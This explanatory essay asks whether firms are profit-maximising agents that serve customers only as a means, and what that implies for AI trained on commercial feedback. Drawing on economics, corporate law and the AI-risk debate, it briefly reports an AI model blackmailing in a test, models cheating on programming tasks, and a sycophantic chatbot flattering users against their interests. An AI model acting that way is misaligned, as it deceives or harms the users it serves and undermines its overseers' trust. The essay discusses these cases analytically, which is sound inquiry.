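# Corporations as profit-seeking optimizers, and the comparison with commercially trained AI

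## What is the argument that firms serve customers only as a means to profit?

The idea that sellers serve buyers out of self-interest is older than the modern company. Its best-known statement is in *The Wealth of Nations*, by the Scottish economist Adam Smith. In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith (1776) noted that a person in a civilised society needs the help of a great many people but barely has time in a whole life to befriend a few. People sometimes fawn on each other to get what they want, as a spaniel does at its master's dinner table, but nobody can fawn on everyone who grows, grinds and bakes their food, so they offer a bargain instead. People expect their dinner, Smith wrote, "not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker" but from these tradesmen's regard for their own interest.

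In that passage Smith argues that buyers don't need to rely on a baker's benevolence to get their bread, though the baker may be benevolent. A stronger claim has since developed from this one, that a firm serves its customers *only* as a means to profit and would neglect or cheat them as soon as that became more profitable. Some writers on artificial intelligence have adopted the stronger claim because they see the firm as a working example of an artificial agent that is useful, popular and indifferent to the people it serves. Others see the same firm as an agent that people live with tolerably well.

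A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only as a means to another goal. If a baker makes good bread because she wants her neighbours to eat well, their eating well is a terminal goal for her. If she makes it because good bread sells, their eating well is an instrumental goal.

These two bakers look the same to a customer. Suppose a loaf costs £1 to make, sells for £2 and is worth £3 to the buyer. The profit is £1. The customer benefit, meaning what a product is worth to a buyer who knows its effects minus its price, is also £1. Adding chalk to the flour would cut the cost to 70p and reduce the loaf's worth to £1.50 for anyone who knew about it. If buyers can taste the chalk, they go elsewhere, so both bakers leave it out. If buyers can't taste it, they still pay £2, so the profit rises to £1.30 while the customer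 benefit falls to minus 50p. The two bakers behave differently only in that second case. Profit here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, and it is a good proxy for value to customers only as long as they can detect changes that make the product worse.

An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, or that an outside process has shaped toward it. A baker who calculates the profit from adding chalk to flour is searching. Market selection can also lead to chalky bread in a town, even if nobody does that calculation, loves money or wishes customers ill. Profitable firms grow and are copied, while unprofitable ones shrink or close. For example, if one mill's flour happens to contain chalk, the bakers who buy it may make more money and open second shops, and their rivals may copy them without asking why it works.

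The same distinction between searching and shaping applies to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It starts as a network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, gradient descent adjusts the numbers to make the right continuations a little more probable. The resulting model can continue text in almost any style, but it is not yet an assistant. The developers then train it on feedback. The model writes answers, people or other programs give each one a score, called the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The feedback is commercial when the reward derives from ratings, retention, sales or profit. A company can also use commercial feedback without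 any training, by trying two versions of a model on the public and keeping the one that people come back to.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument is short. It has four premises about firms and one that extends them to AI.

1. Firms are artificial agents, which have goals and act to achieve them. This is partly a definition and partly an analogy with people and machines.
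2. Markets reward profit, by way of market selection. This is an empirical claim.
3. Firms serve customers where doing so brings profit. This too is empirical.
4. Where customer benefit and profit part, profit wins. Again the claim is empirical, and a good deal depends on how often it holds.
5. Commercial feedback selects among AI systems in much the way that markets select among firms. This is an analogy, although experiments can test parts of it.

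The conclusion is that an AI could please its users and sell very well while caring about their welfare only as a means to something else.

Hardly anyone disputes that firms serve customers when it is profitable, but this doesn't show that profit is their only reason, because a firm that cared about its customers would serve them in those cases too. The word "only" depends on premise 4, and therefore on cases like the undetectable chalk. Smith, who trusted the baker's self-interest to produce dinner, expected such cases. Later in the same work, in the *Conclusion of the Chapter* on the rent of land, he wrote that profit is the end of all the plans and projects of people who live by it, and that their interest always differs in some respects from the public's. He thought dealers want to widen the market, which often suits the public, but also to narrow the competition, which never does, because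 it lets them charge "an absurd tax upon the rest of their fellow-citizens". He advised lawmakers to examine any proposal about trade law from this class with "the most suspicious attention", because its members generally have an interest in deceiving the public and had often done so.

Smith's remarks are the judgement of a shrewd observer and are not based on measurement. Premise 4 also does not follow from premise 2. Market selection removes a kind baker only if kindness costs money and rivals are competitive enough to take advantage. A bakery with loyal customers and a comfortable margin can go decades without adding chalk to its bread. The theory therefore supports only a tendency, which is strongest where margins are thin and cheating is hard to see. Evidence is needed to determine how large that tendency is.

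The argument needs Premise 1 for its conclusion, but not for market selection, which works on firms whether or not they are agents, just as it spread the chalk among bakers who had no plan. Calling customers a *means* implies that someone has ends, so without agency one can conclude only that firms behave as though customers were means to profit. The distinction makes no practical difference to a customer with a chalky loaf, but it matters to someone who wants to use firms to predict what an AI would do in an unfamiliar situation, because such predictions depend heavily on what the system is trying to achieve.

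### How firms became a model for AI

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) is an early and careful defence of the claim that firms are agents in the technical sense. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, uses the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts as an agent whatever we can regard as sensing its surroundings and doing things that affect them. He argues that a corporation qualifies because it has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. In his account, it keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the heads of its staff, and it reasons when one person makes a proposal and others check it against the firm's goals and priorities. The genus in his title includes governments, churches, unions and charities as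 well as for-profit corporations.

Kuipers argues that a large firm is a different agent from the people inside it. His main evidence is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. He grants that the firing could be described as politics among senior managers, but replies that such politics is how a firm decides, much as competition among neurons determines what a brain does. The example shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs. It shows less clearly that Apple had goals of its own, since a crowd is also distinct from each of its members and few people would say that a crowd has a plan.

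Kuipers thought intelligent robots posed very little danger and worried more about firms, which he saw as creatures that already exist. Darwinian selection favours firms that accumulate and protect wealth, and firms have no conscience because they feel no shame or guilt. He suggested that humans therefore face subjugation but do not face extinction, "any more than do the chicken or the dairy cow". The doctrine of the invisible hand holds that self-interested firms compete to give customers better value. Kuipers found it inadequate because it permits a firm to treat people as instruments to optimise or obstacles to remove. He also denied that firms must treat people this way, since a firm may lawfully consider its workers, its community and the environment if it can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. That condition concedes a great deal to the argument he was resisting,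 because it lets a firm consider other people's interests only as a means of serving its shareholders.

Kuipers wrote that selection gives corporations a drive to survive, whereas people design robots, which may or may not have such a drive. This bears directly on premise 5, because the history that shaped firms does not automatically apply to machines.

Two science-fiction writers brought the comparison to a wider public in December 2017. One of them, Charles Stross, gave a keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig and published the text the next month as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018). He described corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" and dated the arrival of artificial intelligence to 1844 at the latest, when a British statute let anyone register a company for a fee. He was criticizing Elon Musk's fear of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose single goal is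 to make paperclips and which turns all the metal in the solar system into them. Stross objected that Musk's own firms were already maximizers of batteries, solar panels and payloads in orbit, designed to maximize the return to shareholders.

Stross's account of what firms want differs from the numbered argument. He said that making money is an *instrumental* goal, as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal, and that the final goal is whatever the company exists to do, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance. He still predicted much the same behaviour, because a company that fails to make money goes bankrupt or becomes part of a bigger one, whatever its founders hoped for. He called this instrumental convergence, a term from the AI literature for the tendency of agents with quite different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. If he is right, even a firm that sincerely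 wants to make good beer can put profit ahead of its customers. The argument then depends only on the weaker claim that a firm cannot do without profit, rather than the claim that profit is all it wants.

Stross's evidence for the pressure was that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts fewer than 20 now. In the talk as he delivered it, he attributed this largely to companies buying each other, which he called predation. But a company that sells itself at a high price has not failed, so the figure shows faster turnover without showing that the market weeds out unprofitable companies. Unlike people who make simpler versions of the argument, Stross acknowledged that existing firms have several agendas at once, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. He also credited safety laws with making modern cars far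 safer than those of the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional, though he thought firms could often bend such laws.

Ted Chiang had made a related argument a little earlier that month, also in response to Musk, who had described a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields so that it can pick more. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) asked why such an intelligent machine would never consider whether this was a good idea, and answered that corporations are machines without that insight and people already live among them. He argued that the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. In his view, technologists who fear a ruthless superintelligence have created "a devil in their own image". Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) soon presented Chiang, Stross and the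 post's author as agreeing that firms are slow AIs, and that their founders are projecting onto computers a fear of the businesses they nominally control.

Chiang's essay also makes the claim about customers bluntly. Facebook's goal, he wrote, is to show people advertisements while making them believe it is doing them a favour, not to connect them to their friends. As proof he pointed out that Facebook offered no paid version without advertising, although many smaller developers did. This is fair evidence that advertising earned more than a paid version would have. It is weaker evidence about customers in the strict sense, because advertisers were the ones paying Facebook, and its users were closer to the product.

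Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the resemblance between corporations and AI and explained it better than Chiang had. He argued that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, so corporations and future AIs would both belong to a family of non-human optimizers. Facebook's staff know that people value friendships away from the screen, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander rejected the inference that fears of AI are therefore groundless. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

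Alexander had two further complaints. The first was that talk of projection can explain away any worry. An amateur therapist might tell a patient that her fears about her husband are really about herself, when the husband is in fact abusing the children. The second was that the worry about AI began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley's billionaires, so the psychology of technology founders could not explain it.

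Several readers objected under the post that Chiang was writing about capitalism, with AI as a lens, and had never argued that AI was safe. They have a point about his emphasis. But Chiang did write that the fears about AI, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon worried him far more, so Alexander was responding to something Chiang had said. Alexander is clearly right that a resemblance to firms cannot show that AI is harmless, but it cannot show that AI is dangerous either. A shared mechanism could be evidence, and looking for one requires examining how companies make and select their AI.

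### Market forces and the values of AI

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argued in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* (2024) that markets and law help shape an AI's values, contrary to the common view that the first team to build a general AI will decide them. Companies usually give customers what they want, and rivals outcompete those that do not. Law constrains companies too. Barnett saw both pressures acting on commercial products such as GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, and found no strong reason to expect them to disappear as models improve. On this view, people who want AI to have good values should pay more attention to market structure and institutions and less to the personal virtue of chief executives.

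This is the same argument as Smith's about the baker, but here premises 2 and 3 are offered as reassurance. Barnett acknowledged its weak points himself. Few firms can afford to train a leading model, so it is harder for a competitor to replace one that serves people badly, and a government might take over the whole industry. A reader commented on *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* that powerful AI could shift power radically, perhaps toward its developers, and could even undermine the state's monopoly on force. A developer in that position would no longer need to please anyone to survive.

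Barnett's argument also depends on the assumption that engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. His claim is therefore about which values companies will *try* to give their products. It leaves open whether the resulting AI would want what customers want or would only have learned what customers reward.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares grant that current AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. But they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that happen to line up with helpfulness under ordinary conditions would both act helpfully in typical cases. Telling them apart requires looking at unusual cases, and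 they find those cases worrying.

Elementary probability partly supports this argument. Evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probability under each. If an indifferent system trained to please would be just as polite as a caring one, that ratio is 1, and even a million polite conversations don't change the odds. People can still disagree about how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, and about what happens when pleasing users and helping them require different actions.

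Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that developers train these models "with a goal of marketing a friendly chatbot to users", so that a friendly manner is little evidence of what lies inside. They reply that one could say this of anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This reply works for colleagues because people know a great deal about what usually motivates them. When a supermarket hands out free biscuits, however, shoppers assume that the biscuits are good for sales, and infer neither poison nor affection. The cookie example assumes that an AI is more like the colleague than the supermarket, which is the question that premise 5 raises.

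Their second reply, about the mechanism, is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted from the goal of reproduction. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little of what an animal comes to know, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is closer to human upbringing. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. AI training differs from market selection in the same way, because a market can't adjust each of a company's habits directly. It can only make the whole company grow or shrink, based on a single figure that luck also affects. Testing two finished versions of a chatbot and keeping the more popular one resembles market selection, but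 training on millions of scored answers gives a developer much finer control.

More precise training, though, fits the model more closely to whatever the score measures. This is good for customers if the score tracks their benefit. If it tracks the user's approval at the end of a conversation, the model will learn to seek that approval. The comparison with upbringing doesn't answer this concern, because a child whose parents reward only flattery learns to flatter. The argument from gradient descent therefore weakens the fear that models will develop unpredictable, alien drives, but does little against the simpler fear that a model will pursue exactly what its developer scored.

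The two camps also disagree about what large firms imply for AI. Barnett and his co-authors cite Microsoft as an agent of middling power, which nobody could easily switch off but which cannot take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar range of power, with time to notice and correct problems. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has made a similar argument from the fact that the world has survived alongside corporations. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, has forecast a gradual loss of control to systems that pursue measurable proxies.

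Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of unusual behaviour include blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, so that it told users what they wanted to hear even when this was untrue or against their interests. Barnett and his co-authors call such behaviour rare and reject their opponents' description of it as alien, calling it human instead. They still count sycophancy among the most plausible risks from future systems. Of the listed examples, sycophancy is also the one that the argument from firms gives most reason to expect, since flattery can raise a rating while lowering the benefit to the customer, and the flattered user, like the buyer of the chalky loaf, may never find out.

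## Is a firm an agent, and does it maximise profit?

Premise 1 treats the firm as an artificial agent with goals, but Kuipers's example of Apple firing Steve Jobs does not show that a firm has goals of its own. Showing that would require explaining how an organisation can hold a view or pursue an aim that the people in it do not share. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think majority voting alone can produce such a view or aim.

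### Group agency

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them vote as follows.

| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
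| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the protection work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should they give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each employee is consistent, since each rejects one of the conditions and therefore rejects the sacrifice. The majority views are inconsistent, because the company holds by majority vote that the danger is serious, the protection effective and the loss bearable, yet still refuses to act. If it follows the last row, it cannot explain its refusal to a safety inspector. If it follows the other three, it makes a sacrifice that all of its owners voted against. It could also overturn one of the majority findings, for example by declaring the danger minor, but that would override its members too.

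The three could avoid the problem for one evening by voting on the pay without discussing reasons. But over several meetings, they may vote in January that the danger is serious and in March that the protection works, and by June be committed to an answer that nobody present would give. Pettit argues that groups with a lasting purpose generally choose consistency over responsiveness to their members, and that a group which does so counts as a subject with intentions of its own.

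Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) restate a theorem they had proved two years earlier about groups of two or more people judging two or more linked propositions. No procedure can always give such a group complete and consistent judgements if it must also accept any individual opinions as long as each person's are consistent, give everyone equal weight, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the opinions on that proposition. A group has to give up one of these conditions.

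In most firms a boss decides, so members' views do not get equal weight. This considerably weakens the argument as applied to business, because a firm that adopts its chief executive's opinions has consistent views simply because they are one person's. The dilemma applies better to boards and committees, but their members can vote tactically. If A expects the company to follow the majority on the reasons, A can falsely vote that the loss is unbearable. That condition then fails by two votes to one and A gets the outcome A wanted, so the "company's view" of what its staff can afford is a product of A's false vote. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the dilemma and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members.

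List has a second argument that doesn't depend on voting. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an intentional agent as anything that has states representing how things are and states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks firms, states and some AI systems qualify. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals to them, and he argues that if a science can't explain something without assuming a property, that is a provisional reason to believe the property is real, as with gravity. On his view, disagreement inside a firm is no objection as long as economists still need to attribute goals to the firm to explain what it does. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

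The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had already attacked the theory on which List relies. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), they complain that what economists call the theory of the firm is really a theory of markets in which the firm is a black box that somehow maximises profit. They describe the firm instead as a "legal fiction" that serves as a centre for contracts among workers, lenders, suppliers, customers and shareholders, each with their own aims. On this account, a firm's behaviour is like a market's, the outcome of a complicated balance between people with conflicting aims. They observe that people rarely think of the wheat market as having intentions but often make that mistake about organisations.

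A company's managers choose the price of its product, check the results against a plan and revise it. Nobody chooses the world price of wheat, so the comparison with wheat goes too far, and it is reasonable to call such a company an agent. But its goal is a compromise among people and may shift when one of them leaves or sells their stake. A firm's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is therefore harder to predict than that of a machine with one fixed aim.

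### Managers, owners and "good enough"

Even if every shareholder wants only profit, the people who run the company may not. Smith expected "negligence and profusion" from directors who manage other people's money, and Jensen and Meckling open their article with the passage. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf with some authority to make decisions. ("Agent" here means a representative, which is not List's sense of the word.) If the principal and the agent both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

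Suppose a baker owns all of her business and is considering spending £1,000 of its money on a grander office. She bears the full cost, so she buys the office only if it is worth at least £1,000 to her. If she then sells nine-tenths of the shares and stays on as manager, the same office costs her £100 and the other shareholders £900, and she will be tempted by any £1,000 comfort worth more than £100 to her. The shareholders can pay for audits (a monitoring cost), and she can pay to bind herself, for instance by guaranteeing to compensate them (a bonding cost). Some waste will remain, because stopping the last of it would cost more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling call this the residual loss. They argue that the problem arises whether or not the firm faces competition in its product market. Investors who foresee the problem pay less for the shares.

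A manager with no selfish aims could still fail to maximise profit, because finding the maximum is hard. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and information *satisfice*, meaning they look for an option that is good enough and then stop. A baker who makes a decent living at £2 a loaf may never find out whether she would earn more at £2.07. Jensen and Meckling thought that readers had misused Simon's work, and that satisficing is just maximisation once the costs of gathering information and deciding are counted. But to know when to stop searching, the baker would need to know what further searching would turn up, which she can't know without doing it. Their argument also makes the claim that firms maximise very hard to refute, since any missed profit can be put down to the cost of looking for it.

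It is more useful to ask how much profit firms forgo than whether they maximise it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, estimated this for American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. They found that shoppers' sensitivity to price varied widely between stores in the same chain. A chain that maximised profit would charge more where shoppers are less sensitive. Most chains instead charged nearly the same price at every store, regardless of local income or competition. The median chain gave up an estimated $16 million of profit a year compared with optimal pricing.

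An example shows how uniform pricing can persist. Suppose an item costs a chain $2. At one store a 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%, and at another it cuts them by 3%. The standard formula puts the most profitable prices at $4 and $3. If the chain charges $3.50 at both, it loses about 2% of its possible profit on the item at the first store and between 5% and 6% at the second. Profit changes fairly little with price near its peak, so head office may not notice much when a price is well off the best one. Not all customers benefit from the missed profit, because shoppers at the second store, who are more sensitive to price, pay 50 cents more than that store's most profitable price.

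Among several explanations, DellaVigna and Gentzkow emphasise managerial inertia. Other economists have suggested that local demand is too hard to estimate precisely, that shoppers resent unequal prices, or that uniform prices soften competition between chains. If resentment or softer competition is the explanation, the $16 million overstates how far the chains were from maximum profit. The study also found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly what the optimal benchmark predicts. The model of the profit-maximising firm therefore predicted a chain's overall price level well, but not its prices in particular neighbourhoods.

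### What the law requires

The economist Milton Friedman's magazine article *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) is an argument about what managers owe to owners. It has no legal force, although the many people who believe that the law obliges every company to maximise profit often have it in mind. Friedman argues that an executive is an employee of the shareholders and should run the business as they wish. That will "generally" mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, but he allows that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, whose manager would then have a different objective. In his view, an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing the owners, customers or staff and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds, whereas a proprietor who spends her own money may do as she likes.

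Friedman also required firms to compete "without deception or fraud". A baker who secretly adds chalk to her bread breaks his rule as well as the law, so he recommends profit-seeking without endorsing the behaviour that premise 4 predicts. He also acknowledged that kindness can be a means to profit. A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract staff and reduce pilfering, then describe this as social responsibility. Friedman called such talk hypocritical window dressing, though he felt little indignation about it.

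Courts distinguished between ends and means long before he did. Miller (2023) cites English decisions of 1864 and 1876 which held that directors may consider customers or employees only as a means to benefit the stockholders. In *Hutton v. West Cork Railway* (1883), another English court added that even this permission lapses when a company is winding up, because generosity can no longer bring it future profit.

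The best-known American statement that companies should be run mainly for their shareholders comes from *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford wanted to keep back profits to expand his factories and cut the price of his cars. The Michigan Supreme Court said that directors may not run a corporation "for the merely incidental benefit of shareholders" and mainly to benefit others (quoted in Rauterberg, *The Corporation's Place in Society*). It made the company pay a large dividend but let the expansion go ahead, on the grounds that judges are not business experts.

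Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, follows the same pattern. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010), eBay owned 28.4% of the classified-advertising company craigslist, and the two men who owned the rest were content to leave most of its advertisements free. They adopted a defensive plan restricting eBay's shares, partly to protect the site's culture of public service. Chandler, the judge, struck the plan down. He wrote that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) notes that many commentators took the ruling as decisive proof that maximising shareholder wealth is the only lawful objective.

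The rest of the judgment doesn't support such a strong reading. Chandler did not tell craigslist to charge for its advertisements. He also let the two men change the board's structure, which took away eBay's guaranteed power to elect a director. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), a law firm's summary, explains that he applied the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess directors who act in good faith and for a rational business purpose. Keeping confidential information from a competitor was such a purpose. Berger and Murray, two practising lawyers, say the rule is as strong as ever. A board that wants to raise wages or refuse a lucrative contract can nearly always say that this will be profitable in the long run, and a court will rarely disagree. Ford and the owners of craigslist got into trouble largely because they openly said they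 had aims other than profit.

Legal scholars still disagree about whether the law lets companies temper profit with other values. Lyman Johnson and David Millon argue that it gives them broad discretion to do so, and point out that Delaware lets founders write any lawful purpose into a company's documents. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, answers them in *Corporate Power Is Corporate Purpose II*. He passionately agrees that the law *ought* to give companies this discretion, but says it doesn't, because only stockholders have rights they can enforce. He fears that pretending otherwise will delay reform. His point about enforcement is hard to rebut, since a customer who feels neglected can sue over a defective product or a false claim, but not over the directors' priorities.

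No general rule requires a company to maximise its profit in a given year or decision, so the common belief is wrong. It is partly right, though, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must treat the stockholders' benefit as the end and may serve customers as a means to it, with wide freedom in choosing the means. This comes close to making the "only" in the original argument part of the directors' duties, but the rule covers what directors should aim at, and we can't infer from it what a particular director cares about.

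Founders who dislike the rule can choose another form. Maryland created the benefit corporation in 2010, and Delaware passed its own version in 2013. A Delaware public benefit corporation is still a for-profit company with shareholders, but it names a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. Customer welfare can then lawfully be an end in itself. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has this form. Enforcement remains weak, because only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the balancing, and customers cannot. (A "B Corp" label is something else, a certificate from a private non-profit organisation.)

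### What shareholders want

If directors must serve shareholders, it matters what shareholders want. *Androids and Corporations* (Donaldson, 2019) quotes the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that shareholder welfare is not the same as market value. Many shareholders pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car, so they would presumably want their companies to act in the same way. Friedman argued that shareholders can spend their profits on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales reply that a company can often avoid a harm far more cheaply than its owners can repair it. If dumping waste in a river saves a company £1 million and cleaning the river costs £5 million, shareholders who care about the river are worse off with the dividend.

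This is a good objection to Friedman on his own terms, because it accepts his premise that managers serve owners and disputes only what owners want. It is less clear how much it changes in practice. Paying a little more for coffee is weak evidence that someone would accept a smaller pension. Money is also the only thing that thousands of shareholders can be expected to agree on. Donaldson points out that their values have no natural limit, since some may want their company to oppose gay marriage and others may want it to promote libertarian causes.

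Investors may disagree even about financial goals. Someone who owns shares across the whole stock market loses when one company profits by damaging the others. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a stockholder sued the leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, for increasing the company's value at the expense of the wider economy. The Delaware court was sceptical of making directors serve diversified investors by default, but noted that a company's planners could write such a duty into its governance.

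"Profit-seeking" is most accurate for listed companies with scattered shareholders, particularly where executives' pay depends on the share price. It is less accurate where a founder or family holds control. Craigslist's controlling owners, for example, spent years passing up revenue that eBay wanted to collect. The term can be wrong for a benefit corporation or a workers' cooperative, whose owners may want safe jobs more than a dividend. Donaldson thinks a firm's proper aim also depends on its business, so that a maker of ball bearings may aim at profit alone, while a hospital or drug company should also aim at health. All of these firms have to cover their costs, which is Stross's weaker claim. Rauterberg goes further and argues that today's market punishes any ethical conduct that cuts into profit, so firms may have to act as profit-maximisers whatever their owners prefer.

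Even a large listed company seldom maximises profit. The supermarket evidence suggests that such a company will seek profit in its big decisions but overlook a good deal of it in the small ones.

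## Do markets favour the firms that serve customers best?

A supermarket chain that misses some possible profit can stay in business for decades if its rivals set prices no better. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that a firm survives by making a positive profit, even if it could make more, and that its motives make no difference. He compared business to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

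Alchian thought "maximise profit" was useless advice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a baker can open a stall that will earn between £8,000 and £12,000, or a café that may earn £50,000 or lose £20,000. Nobody can tell her which will earn more. She can only decide which range of outcomes she prefers, and a cautious baker and a bold one may reasonably disagree.

Economists can still predict which firms will last. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They are there by luck, though they may look far-sighted. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course. Similarly, a rise in wages can reduce the number of workers per machine in an industry even if no owner ever adjusts his staff. The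 firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the others, and more of them survive.

Alchian warned against taking a firm's long life as proof of skill, though he did not believe that business was all luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead, and after ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing. Real firms also experiment and copy what seems to have worked for others, but neither method reliably finds the best policy. Alchian explained customary mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets as the result of copying. He compared experimenters to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound.

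Customers can take only a little comfort from this theory, because a dishonest baker can also cover her costs, and competition can spread a good practice only after somebody has tried it.

### From surviving to maximising

Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in a 1953 essay on economic method. "Let the apparent immediate determinant of business behavior be anything at all", he wrote, including habit or chance. He argued that a firm prospers and can expand if it happens to act as an informed profit-maximiser would, and otherwise loses resources and needs outside help to keep going. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms *as if* they maximised their expected returns. *Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a collection on evolutionary ideas about business strategy, rightly calls Alchian's version much milder, because he expected only that survivors would be better than their actual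 rivals.

A firm can outperform its rivals and still fall short of the best possible performance. Another economist, Stephen Enke, suggested in 1951 that intense competition closes this gap over time. If enough firms try enough things, some will come close to the best policy by luck or skill, and prices will fall until only those firms can cover their costs. This is plausible for wheat farms but less so for an industry with three firms, and Enke himself excluded isolated monopolies.

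Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that this critique is less well known than the essay it criticises. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds. Firms in the model grow by reinvesting the profits they do not pay out to their owners, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. But Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that the model keeps prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so one way of running a business is always the most profitable.

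Nelson and Winter saw that in a real market, the most profitable kind of firm can change as firms grow. Suppose bakeries that make plain loaves earn more than bakeries that make fancy ones. The plain bakeries expand and the price of plain bread falls, until the fancy bakeries are more profitable. By then, some fancy bakeries may already have closed. In Blume and Easley's model of a whole economy, only profit-maximisers would remain if competition between firms ever settled down, but it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (1987) called the selection argument an informal "crutch" for standard theory. This seems fair, since many economists had relied on the argument without checking when it worked.

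### How firms that do not maximise can outlast firms that do

Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) describes a market in which the profit-maximising firms are the ones that fail. In the model, a firm earns an uncertain amount each period, adds it to its capital and pays some of the capital to its owners. It fails when its capital runs out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all payments to owners, with later payments counting for less.

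Each additional pound of capital is less useful to a firm than the last, and at some point it is worth less to the owners inside the firm than in their hands. A profit-maximising firm therefore caps its capital and pays out everything above the cap. This policy is best for the owners, but it limits the firm's cushion against losses, and sooner or later a run of bad years will use up that cushion.

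Suppose a bakery gains £10,000 in a good year and loses £10,000 in a bad one, and that six years in ten are good. Its earnings average £2,000 a year. If it starts with £50,000 in cash and never holds more than that, five bad years in a row will ruin it, and the chance of that in any given five years is about 1%. The bakery is certain to fail eventually, on average after about 74 years. Suppose a second bakery also starts with £50,000 but pays its owner £1,000 every year and keeps the rest, with no limit on the cash it holds. It has about a two-in-three chance of never failing. The second owner is poorer for many years and her bakery holds far more cash than it needs, so she is not maximising profit.

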